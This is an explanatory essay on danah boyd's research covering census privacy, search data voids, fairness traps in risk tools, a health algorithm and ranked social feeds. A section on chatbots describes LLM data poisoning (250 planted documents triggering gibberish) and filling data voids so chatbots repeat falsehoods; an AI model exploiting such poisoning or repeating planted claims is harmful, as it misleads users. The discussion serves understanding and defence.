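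They also warned that politicians could exploit an honest disagreement among experts. boyd and Dan Bouk had described precedents in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, a historical paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the 1920s, for example, statisticians argued over the fairest formula for dividing House seats, and politicians hostile to immigrants used the argument for their own ends.

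The ban of June 2026 lends some support to the warning. Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, reproduces the order in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The order requires the bureau to prefer "coarsening", such as rounding or reporting a range, to withhold figures only as a last resort, and never to add noise. Its stated aim is accuracy, but Desfontaines points out that it cannot remove the trade-off. The bureau must still keep answers confidential, so it will have to publish less about small places or protect people less well. For example, it might publish a figure for a township but not for a village of 40 people within it.

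Bureau officials conceded as much in August, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The bureau has indefinitely delayed the one-year results of the American Community Survey, which businesses and local governments use every year. Even critics of the 2020 method, who had wanted better small-area data and may now get none, are deeply concerned, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), a briefing from APDU, an association of people who use public data.

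### Data voids

People who doubt census figures can ask who made them and how. boyd expects official statistics to provide this information, and she complains that a 2026 bureau report on non-citizens voting came out without its authors' names, methods or measures of data quality. But people online sometimes make data to deceive others, and they hide where it came from because the deception depends on secrecy.

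Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine, noticed that some searches bring up almost nothing useful. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) named the problem. A data void is a search term for which little reliable material exists, so whoever publishes first can fill the results. Golebiewski and boyd distinguish search from social media feeds because a person searching has asked a question and wants an answer. Their fuller 2019 report describes five types of data void.

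| Type of void | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Breaking news | Many people suddenly search for a name or place that hardly anyone had written about |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators invent a phrase, publish pages about it, and then get the public to search for it |
| Outdated terms | Reliable writers have stopped using a word, so old or hostile pages dominate the results |
| Fragmented concepts | Political camps use different words for the same thing and so find different pages |
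| Problematic queries | The question contains a false or hateful assumption, so few reliable writers have used its wording |

A mass shooting in 2017 shows how manipulators fill gaps in search results when news breaks. Before 5 November, a search for Sutherland Springs, a tiny community in Texas, returned maps and other pages that software generates for any place. That day a gunman killed more than two dozen people in its church, and people everywhere searched for the town. Reporters needed hours to establish who he was. Meanwhile, users of Twitter and online forums claimed that he belonged to antifa, a loose movement of left-wing activists, and included the town's name in their posts. Google had few other new pages to show, and it displayed some of these tweets with its results. Newsweek then ran an article about the rumour. Its headline began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs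 Murders" and only afterwards attributed the claim to far-right media, so a reader who saw a shortened version would have taken it as confirmation.

Careful journalism eventually filled this void, as it usually does after big news. The void around a strategically coined term can last longer, because reporters have no reason to write about a phrase until the public knows it. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the people seeding such phrases built a whole "ecology" of pages rather than sending readers to one website, so that a curious person would find several sources that seemed to agree. DISARM's *Identify Data Voids*, an entry in a catalogue of manipulation techniques, lists the search for such gaps as part of planning an influence operation.

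Most data voids do no harm because nobody searches for those terms. Golebiewski and boyd say the damage usually starts when an event leads many people to search for the same term. Filling every void in advance is therefore impractical, and a search company does better to watch for sudden surges in searches for terms that return few results.

### Do chatbots repeat the material?

A chatbot can make the dubious pages that fill a data void more persuasive, because it may blend two of them into one fluent answer. A search page at least shows which sites its results come from.

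The main test so far involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that publishes pro-Russian material in many languages. Few people visit the sites, and some researchers suspect that the network is writing for AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported questioning ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of their answers. But NewsGuard chose stories it knew were circulating, and in its questions it sometimes treated the false story as true or asked for help spreading it, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer false answers.

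Later that year, researchers including Maxim Alyukov and Mykola Makhortykh tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, a much lower figure. Kremlin-linked sites were mentioned in 8% of the answers, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed, and mostly where better sources were scarce. The researchers concluded that data voids were a more likely cause than successful grooming. The study was small, and companies have since replaced the models in both tests.

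In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried to fill a data void. He published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that did not exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The case shows how little work it can take to fill a void when nobody else has written on the subject, though a single case can't show how often such attempts succeed.

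An engineer would call all this bad data and ask how the bad page got in. If the chatbot searched the web before answering, the problem is retrieval. The engineer can rank sources by reliability, require a second independent source, or have the chatbot say that it found only one page. If the model learned the falsehood during training, the engineer has to filter the training text, which is difficult. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for small models and for models more than twenty times larger. Planting a false belief is harder to measure and may take more documents.

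The engineer's description leads to repairs more directly than boyd's does. A chatbot that required a second source would not have praised Germain's appetite. But filters can only choose among existing pages. After a shooting in a small town, there is no reliable page until a reporter has called the sheriff, and a region without a newspaper may never get one. In those cases, the engineer can at best make the chatbot say it has no reliable answer.

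The two explanations also predict different things, so researchers could test them against each other. If chatbots pick up the falsehoods from planted text in their training data, they should repeat them even with web search turned off. If data voids are the cause, chatbots should repeat the falsehoods mostly on subjects with little coverage, and the repetition should fall soon after reliable outlets publish on those subjects.

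## Fairness and the five abstraction traps

Engineers try to make software fair by changing the data, the model or the rule that turns a score into a decision. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that much of this work is misdirected because fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, "not properties of the technical tools within". When a company uses a program to rank job applicants, the fairness of its hiring also depends on who applied, what the manager does with the ranking and whether a rejected applicant can object.

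boyd's co-authors were Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and the sociologist Janet Vertesi. They were criticising their own field, and Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had helped to write one of the papers that the article uses as an example. Their target was abstraction, which computer science students learn about in their first lectures. It means describing a piece of software by what goes in and what comes out, and ignoring everything else. A programmer who sorts a list doesn't have to know whether it contains prices or surnames. But a fairness researcher who ignores where the inputs came from and what happens to the outputs may be ignoring the unfairness itself. Selbst and colleagues describe five ways of making this mistake, which they call traps.

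Tools can still be a cause of unfairness, just as bad brakes can cause a crash.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

The article's main example is the risk assessment tool that American courts use after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or keep them in jail until trial. The tool estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date and sometimes how likely they are to commit another crime.

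Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames for studying such a tool. In the algorithmic frame, a researcher has records of past defendants, each labeled with whether the person came to court, and asks how well the tool predicts those labels. They argue that she can't define fairness in this frame because the only goal is to match the labels. In the data frame, she also examines the records and labels. She might compare error rates by race, or ask whether the records reflect biased policing. Much of the research on fair machine learning uses this frame.

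The sociotechnical frame adds the judge and the court, and the researcher measures who goes home and who stays in jail. The tool doesn't decide these outcomes, which are the ones that matter to a defendant.

### The framing trap

A researcher falls into the framing trap when she leaves out a part of the system that affects whether the outcome is fair. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 defendants would have appeared in court if released. The judge releases everyone the tool doesn't flag and some of those it does flag.

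| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who would have appeared | 100 | 100 |
| The tool wrongly flags | 20 | 20 |
| The judge releases anyway | 10 | 2 |
| Stay in jail | 10 | 18 |

The tool's error rate is 20% in both groups, but the court needlessly jails 18% of Group B and 10% of the other group, a gap of 8 percentage points. A vendor could truthfully advertise equal error rates even though defendants in Group B were almost twice as likely to be jailed needlessly.

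An engineer who knew about this judge could close the gap by having the tool wrongly flag only 11 people in Group B. The judge jails nine-tenths of those flagged in that group, so about ten people in each group would stay in jail. But the tool would then apply a different standard to each group, which a court might not allow. The calculation would also fail as soon as the judge changed her habits or retired.

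Judges depart from the scores unevenly. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is (… and what it is not)* (2021) describes research by Alex Albright on Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white.

As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues propose what the sociologist John Law called "heterogeneous engineering", which means designing for the people and the machines together. A mobile phone, for example, works only if there are also masts, chargers, phone companies and regulators. Nobody can model everything around a court, so they suggest including at least one social element along with the technical one, and stating what the fairness guarantee covers. The vendor in the example would have to say that it guarantees equal rates of wrongful flags, but that the guarantee does not cover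 jail.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) finds the same trap in studies that treat fairness and accuracy as competing goals. Researchers often measure accuracy as agreement with past labels. Suppose discrimination by lenders led a bank to record some Black applicants as likely defaulters when they would have repaid. A model that corrects this will disagree with the records, so a researcher will score it as less accurate and attribute the loss to fairness, although the model is right about more people. But if the labels are reliable and the groups really differ, forcing the model to flag both groups equally often will usually make it less accurate.

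### The portability trap

Programmers admire code that works anywhere. The same method can predict which borrower will default, which employee will perform poorly and which defendant will reoffend. Some fairness researchers have tried to make fairness equally portable. One paper that Selbst and colleagues cite describes how to build a "fair wrapper" around any classifier.

The harm an error does depends on the setting. If an applicant wrongly passes the first screening, the employer loses an hour on an interview, but an applicant who is wrongly rejected loses the job. A fairness rule for hiring might therefore focus on good applicants whom the software rejects. In a bail hearing, wrongly flagging a defendant may be the worse error, because it can put that person in jail. A rule that worked well for hiring could focus on the wrong error if a court used it.

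Selbst and colleagues compare this with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for the electricity. Akrich called a designer's expectations about users a "script". The remedy is to write the script down, including who should use the software, for which decision and on what assumptions, and to check it again in each new place. Even two courts in the same state may differ too much to share a tool. Statistical methods for adapting a model to new data help only partly, because they can adjust for older defendants in the next county but can't be used to find out whether its judges ignore the scores.

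"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" overstates the portability trap when it claims that moving software to a new context will "always" disrupt the outcomes its designers intended. It gives no count of how often that happens, and some parts of fairness research do apply across contexts. For example, comparing error rates by race is useful for both speech recognition and bail decisions, even though a gap that is acceptable in one may be unacceptable in the other.

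### The formalism trap

Researchers have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness. The formalism trap is treating one of them as the full meaning of fairness. One problem with this is that the definitions conflict.

Another invented risk assessment scores 100 defendants in Group A and 100 in Group B. The base rate, the share who would miss court, is 50% in Group A and 20% in Group B. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of the people who would miss court (its true positive rate) and 20% of those who would appear (its false positive rate).

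| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court | 50 | 20 |
| The tool flags, of these | 35 | 14 |
| Would appear | 50 | 80 |
| The tool flags, of these | 10 | 16 |
| Flags that are right | 35 of 45 (78%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) explains three families of measures that researchers use to judge such a tool. Separation requires equal true and false positive rates in both groups, and the tool satisfies it. Sufficiency requires a flag to be equally likely to be right in both groups. The tool fails this because its flags are usually right in Group A and usually wrong in Group B. Independence requires the tool to flag both groups equally often, and the tool fails this too because it flags 45 in Group A and 30 in Group B.

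A better formula wouldn't remove the conflict between separation and sufficiency. The odds that a flag is right are

base odds × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 for both groups. The base odds are 1 in Group A (50 to 50) and 0.25 in Group B (20 to 80), so the odds that a flag is correct are 3.5 and 0.875, or probabilities of 78% and 47%. If the error rates are equal, the flags can be equally reliable only when the base rates are also equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

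Suppose an engineer requires that flags also be right 78% of the time in Group B, and that the tool still catch 14 of the 20 people who would miss court. The tool can then wrongly flag only 4 of the 80 who would appear, or 5%. People who would appear are now four times as likely to be flagged if they are in Group A as if they are in Group B.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that its scores were equally predictive for each group. Both were right, and two teams of researchers then proved that a risk score can meet both standards only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

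There is no mathematical way to decide which equality matters more. Selbst and colleagues lean towards equal false positive rates in criminal justice, because false positives keep people locked up and deepen existing disparities. That is a good reason, but a judge also needs to know how likely a flag is to be correct for each group. In the example, a judge who treated all flags alike would be relying on flags that are wrong 53% of the time for Group B.

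The other problem is that there may be no formula that captures what people mean by fairness, because part of that meaning is procedural. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. The law of disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking hiring tests, is also procedural. If the tool above screened job applicants and rejected everyone it flagged, 55% of Group A and 70% of Group B would pass, a ratio of 79%. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of discrimination, and computer scientists have turned this guideline into a formal measure. In law, however, a low ratio is only the first step in a case. Even if the employer has a good business reason for the test, the rejected applicants can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

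Fairness also depends on context, and people disagree about it. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, a 2026 synthesis of earlier reviews, found no universal definition of fairness, because what people consider equitable depends on cultural, legal and social norms. A definition written into code doesn't update itself when those norms change.

Selbst and colleagues still see a place for mathematics, but they want researchers to ask whose problem each definition of fairness solves and, when building a tool, to listen to the people it will be used to judge. In a bail hearing, that could mean using a model simple enough to explain and giving the defence lawyer a formal chance to dispute the score. They warn against "rhetorical closure", in which designers declare the problem of fairness solved because the software satisfies an equation.

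### The ripple effect trap

New technology changes how people around it behave. Before risk assessments, a probation officer might advise the judge, who would decide for herself how likely the defendant was to come back. A judge who is given a score may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. Her response may also change after she has seen hundreds of scores. People fall into the ripple effect trap when they predict the tool's effects from how judges behaved before it arrived.

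A tool that scores dangerousness can also change what a court tries to achieve. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation, and these may get less attention when only dangerousness has a score. Defendants may also change how they answer questions. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and defendants can easily guess that a lower number is safer. If people start to lie, a model that relies on honest answers will become less accurate.

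People can also use new tools in old disputes. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians were already struggling over who could interpret images, and the scanners became part of that struggle. A county might adopt a risk assessment to release more people, and after an election a new government might use the same scores to detain more people.

Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies and "what if" scenarios. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, offer a more technical remedy, a causal model that represents how one change leads to another. For example, a single parent who wins a scholarship can work fewer hours, study more, get better grades and improve their chance of getting into law school. A regulator could change the scholarship rule in the model and follow the effects. But several causal models can fit the same data,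 so the regulator needs experiments and people who know the subject to choose between them. Such a model could include the judge who defers to a score, but only if the people building it thought to ask how judges behave.

### The solutionism trap

Someone who starts with a tool and works outwards to its social setting may improve it at every step without asking whether anyone should build it. This is the solutionism trap, and boyd has since made a related criticism of laws that require companies to fix social problems through design. Selbst and colleagues suggest considering the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build the tool. If the aim is to have fewer people in jail before trial, a county could simply release people charged with non-violent crimes unless there is a strong reason not to. If a law requires a risk assessment, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, the designer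 should still consider the other four traps and publish any limits she finds.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" says modelling may never work when people are still fighting over what fairness means or when the system is too complex to model. In the second case, it calls for "heavy resistance" to new technology. This is less convincing, because a judge without a tool faces the same complexity and may also be biased. Elsewhere, the article does tell researchers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process. A county could do this directly by assigning some cases to judges alone, some to judges with scores and some to release by default. It could then count who in each group was jailed, missed court or was arrested again.

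### What computing can contribute

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, accept much of this criticism. They agree, for example, that a program that equalises college offers could become a cheap substitute for improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods. But they argue that computer scientists can help even people who want deeper change, and describe four ways to do so.

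Researchers can use computing to diagnose a problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial facial analysis systems worked much worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and after further research and campaigning, several cities banned police use of facial recognition. Neither outcome required the researchers to build a fairer system. The risk is that people start treating a measure as a target, as some employers do when they check the ratio in the 80% guideline and neglect other kinds of discrimination.

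Computing can also force people to state what they want. At a bail hearing, the legal question is whether the defendant will flee or hurt someone, but many tools predict any missed court date, including one missed because there was no bus. Whoever writes the program has to choose which outcome to predict, and others can then challenge that choice. Similarly, a government that wants to protect families from sudden losses of income could minimise the number who fall into hardship or protect the family at greatest risk. Abebe and colleagues report that these two aims sometimes produce exactly opposite rankings of the same families.

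A third role is rebuttal, or showing what technology can't do. The proofs about risk scores are an example, and Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the article, worked on one of them. When US immigration officials wanted an algorithm to predict which visa applicants would contribute to society, computing experts told them that no method could do this reliably, and the officials later dropped the plan. Rebuttals can backfire, though, because objecting that a surveillance camera doesn't work may lead to one that works.

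Finally, computing can act as a synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is mainly about poverty, but it probably reached more readers because it also covered algorithms. That focus may, however, leave readers wanting better algorithms rather than action on poverty.

Diagnosis and rebuttal avoid the solutionism trap because either can end without anyone building a system. The precision behind the formalism trap can also be useful, because writing a goal as a formula exposes a choice that a phrase like "best interests of the child" can hide. This works only if outsiders can see and challenge the formula, which Abebe and colleagues concede is not guaranteed. Diagnosis alone doesn't avoid the framing trap. An audit can establish that a facial recognition system has equal error rates for every group, but the police could still use it to follow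 people to a protest.

### Changing what a health algorithm predicts

The best evidence for technical repair comes from American health care. Hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

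The software did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the next year and treated them as a measure of need. But less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, about $1,800 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty and distrust can keep people from treatment. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. In the terms of the formalism trap, the software roughly satisfied sufficiency for costs but not for health, so the result of applying the same formula depended on what the designers had chosen to predict.

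Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy, the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer, which had found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the team changed only what the software predicted, from future cost to an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

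Changing the label removed most of the measured gap without any reform of American medicine, which counts against the view that technical fixes only distract from injustice. Selbst and colleagues could correctly reply that the team found the right label only because it understood why sick people go without care, which is the kind of knowledge that abstraction discards. The study escapes the formalism trap because the researchers chose their measure by asking what the programme was for.

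The study also avoids the framing trap, because the researchers checked what doctors did with the scores. For many patients, the software only prompts a doctor to consider the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The doctors corrected little of the bias, so studying the software alone would have given nearly the right answer. A narrow frame missed 8 points in the example with the judge and about one point here, so the size of the gap has to be measured in each case.

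The study falls into the ripple effect trap. The 84% comes from a test on existing records, which didn't measure whether patients became healthier or whether hospitals started recording diagnoses differently once diagnoses brought extra help.

### Bias that comes from the model

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to a label, which is part of the data. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argues that a model's design also matters, because some designs do more harm than others even with the same data. FinRegLab's summary of the paper gives as examples the choices of how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy. Both can affect accuracy for groups that are rare in the data.

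Differential privacy shows how this can happen. The noise it adds distorts small census counts more than large ones. In model training, noise can also hide a pattern that appears in only a few examples, while leaving common patterns almost intact. If most of the examples come from one group, the model may stay accurate for that group and become less accurate for everyone else, even though nobody changed the data or intended to discriminate.

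Hooker's argument matters because collecting better data is often impractical. *Bias in the Machine?* explains that fixing the data requires the designer to know in advance which traits will matter and to have complete labels for them. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* adds that human datasets often reflect existing inequalities, so a perfectly balanced one may not be available. A designer can still change the model's architecture or what its training rewards, once somebody has chosen which kind of fairness to aim for.

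This counts against the strongest version of the social account. Tech Policy Press' *Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems*, discussing a recruiting algorithm at Amazon, claims that bias "isn't a problem of the algorithms themselves". If two models learn from the same records and one makes more mistakes about women, part of the problem is in the algorithm. Selbst and colleagues can accept this, but they write much more about judges and institutions than about design choices of this kind.

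Hooker's approach avoids the portability trap, because a designer who follows it can't assume that a privacy method will be harmless just because it was harmless on other data. But it doesn't avoid the framing trap. Making Amazon's software equally accurate for women would improve it, but we still wouldn't know whom the managers hired.

Purely social remedies can fail in a similar way, by ignoring how the software works. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021), a review of 310 articles, gives the example of a seemingly protective rule that forbids organisations to collect data on gender or ethnicity. Many methods for detecting and correcting discrimination need those data.

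### The traps and language models

The traps article has been widely read, and work on AI safety now cites it too, including *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). Its effect on how engineers define fairness is harder to see. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from the human sciences. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness by how a system distributes its results. Nineteen also treated it as a formal property of the software, and 19 considered whether the process was fair. The human sciences put more weight on history and unequal power. Some of that contrast comes from how the studies were chosen, since one criterion for including the human-science studies was that they criticised engineers' approaches. Still, more than half of the engineering reviews left out procedure,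 which Selbst and colleagues consider part of what fairness means.

Language models make the formalism trap worse. A researcher can count the errors in a bail tool's scores, but a chatbot produces paragraphs of text. *Bias Ahead* (2026) points out that these can be unfair through tone, framing or what they leave out, and that standard fairness measures don't capture this. For example, a model might write equally positive references for a man and a woman but praise his ideas and her helpfulness, a difference that wouldn't show up in a count of positive references.

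One response is to have software check and revise a model's reply before the user receives it. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale and Palomba, 2026) proposes three reusable design patterns in which several AI agents do this. In a preliminary test with eight combinations of models, the system found violations and arrived at compliant replies every time, though its behavior varied with the model families it combined.

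Checking each reply in use improves on testing a model once before release, and it could catch the problem with the two references. But treating the check as reusable risks the portability trap, because a check that works for a tutoring app may miss what is unfair in a benefits office, where a polite and even-handed reply can still leave out the deadline for an appeal. Even a good reply won't help if the caseworker ignores it. A harder test would put the same system into both places, let people there say which replies were unfair, and compare the decisions they received with and without the system.

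## Ranked feeds and how much blame algorithms deserve

Hospital software overlooked sick Black patients because it predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Engineers who build social media feeds also have to choose what to predict, usually whether a user will react to a post. boyd said little about this choice when she studied teenagers on MySpace and Facebook, but she now sees it as one reason such platforms have stopped being social.

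boyd (2026), in *Social Media Is Now Parasocial Media*, argues that people on the big platforms are far more likely to scroll than to post, and that what they watch is often "strategically produced and algorithmically curated". The word "parasocial" goes back to Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, who used it in 1956 for television viewers who felt that they knew the performers, according to Mishra's *From Spectator to Specimen* (2026). A teenager may know the name of a creator's dog and worry when the creator is ill, but the creator doesn't know that she exists. Such ties can be intense, boyd writes in a passage quoted in Brooke's *Indefinition* (2026), but they don't produce "social fabric".

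### From friends to creators

In an interview quoted by Downes (2026), boyd says that most people who logged in to MySpace, Facebook or Twitter in 2006 posted regularly, but that "a very small subset" of users now publishes what appears on the major sites. Meta's figures support her claim about the present. In the US government's monopoly case against it in 2025, Meta reported that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, viewing posts from friends. Meta had reason to stress these numbers, because the government accused it of monopolising the business of keeping up with friends, but the judge accepted them.

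The contrast with 2006 is probably too sharp, since many Twitter users were already only reading by 2012, as boyd and Crawford had noted. Sipley (2026), in *Why should we teach lurker literacies in the parasocial media age*, adopts boyd's term but argues that people who read without posting participate actively, with effects offline. boyd partly anticipates this in the blog post *Where Has Social Media Gone* (boyd, 2026), where she grants that television was social too, because people discussed it at work the next day. But she thinks watching something to discuss it is different from having a conversation, and online audiences are now so fragmented that colleagues may have watched nothing in common.

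Friends still talk online, but much of that talk has moved to group chats and direct messages. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2023 that teenagers spent more time in its direct messages than in its feed. Someone who sends a creator's video to five friends is using the same app to follow a creator and to talk to friends, so "parasocial" describes the feed better than the whole app. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *From Social to Parasocial Media* cites a Pew survey in which 74% of teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends.

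boyd's explanation for the change combines business and technology. As Levin summarises it in *Social Media has Evolved into Something Beyond Social Networking*, a few corporations came to control the platforms, and in pursuit of the growth that investors wanted, they found scrolling more profitable than friendship. They then rewarded polished posts that creators had designed to do well in the ranking. She also borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's term "enshittification", for platforms that attract people with something they value and later remake it around whatever earns money.

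Ranking may not be the only reason that people post less. *Why Don't We Post (Like We Used To)* (Sarmiento, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) explains teenagers' decline in posting through context collapse, the mixing of different audiences. This could keep teenagers from posting even if the feed were chronological. If context collapse is the main reason, posting should also have declined on services that mixed the same audiences but didn't rank posts.

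boyd thinks the name matters because "social media" has made people judge the platforms by what they were in 2006. A regulator who thinks of Instagram as a meeting place will worry mainly about who can contact whom. One who thinks of it as a broadcaster will also ask who picks the programmes. The Cyberbullying Research Center draws a similar lesson for parents, who tend to ask teenagers what they have posted but not what they have been watching. A name can direct attention in this way, but it can't establish what caused the change.

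The essay gives technology a larger causal role than *It's Complicated* did. The book traced long hours online mainly to teenagers' wish to see their friends. In the essay, a company's ranking rule affects whether a friend's post appears at all. This answers part of David Beer's early complaint that boyd neglected software and its owners. She still doesn't treat software as an independent force. Brooke counts four places where the short essay raises the question of inevitability, each time to remind readers that companies and governments could have chosen differently. She also hasn't concluded that platforms explain teenagers' distress. In October 2026, she wrote in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (boyd, 2026) that teenagers had taught her that Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for much of that distress, was wrong.

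### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens an app, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this person is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top:

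score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Engagement-ranking software might give a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15 when ranking a friend's holiday photo against a stranger's provocative post.

| | Friend's photograph | Stranger's provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Points from likes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
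| Points from comments | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The provocation ranks first, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it as the photograph. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring provocations, because the formula counts "How dare you" and "Congratulations" as one comment each, and people argue with strangers more readily than they congratulate friends. The two posts would tie if a comment counted as much as 3.75 likes, and the photograph would rank first if a comment counted for less.

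Real formulas have more terms. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). The weights Twitter published that month made a reply worth 27 likes and heavily penalized tweets the user was likely to report. A high weight for replies can be reasonable, because replies are much rarer than likes and would hardly affect the order if the two were weighted equally.

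A platform with good intentions can also choose bad ranking weights. Facebook made comments count for more in 2018 because it wanted more conversation among friends and family. Its staff later warned that the change was rewarding outrage, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021.

An engineer could add a term for the chance that the user, if asked, would say she wants to see posts like this one. If that chance is 0.6 for the photograph and 0.3 for the provocation, any weight above 1.5 puts the photograph first. Many platforms already use such survey answers a little. But Milli and colleagues point out that users answer few surveys and click constantly, so survey answers are harder to predict than clicks.

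### What people see

The evidence that ranking changes what people see is strong, because a researcher can collect a ranked feed and a chronological one for the same person at the same time. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each user, covering the page so the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant then rated all the tweets in random order.

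Participants judged the ranked tweets to be angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. For political tweets, the difference was 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD each. The chronological tweets came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so ranking added these differences on top of that choice.

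In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found other differences on the same platform, since renamed X. They compared the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred Americans in the summer of 2023. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, while posts by political activists were 27% more common and those by entertainment accounts 21%. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

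Switching to chronological order can improve a feed in some ways and worsen it in others. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 US election, and randomly assigned some of them to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Meta's ranking had therefore increased users' exposure to some kinds of bad material and reduced their exposure to others.

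The available evidence on TikTok is mostly about what the feed contains. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a paper on how to design such experiments, cites a study in Nature that found systematic partisan skews on TikTok during the 2024 US election.

### What people feel

Milli and colleagues' participants also said that the ranked tweets made them angrier (by 0.27 SD) and slightly increased their sadness, anxiety and happiness. Overall, they wanted to see the ranked tweets a little more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), which counts against the idea that engagement ranking only exploits people's weaknesses. The preference was reversed for political tweets (−0.18 SD), so Twitter's algorithm was selecting political posts that held people's attention but that they would rather not have seen.

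Giving people what they say they want has a drawback too. When the researchers reordered each participant's 20 or so tweets by those stated wishes, the top ten became less angry and less partisan. But this was almost entirely because tweets from the reader's opponents had dropped out of the top ten. Tweets hostile to those opponents remained about as common as before.

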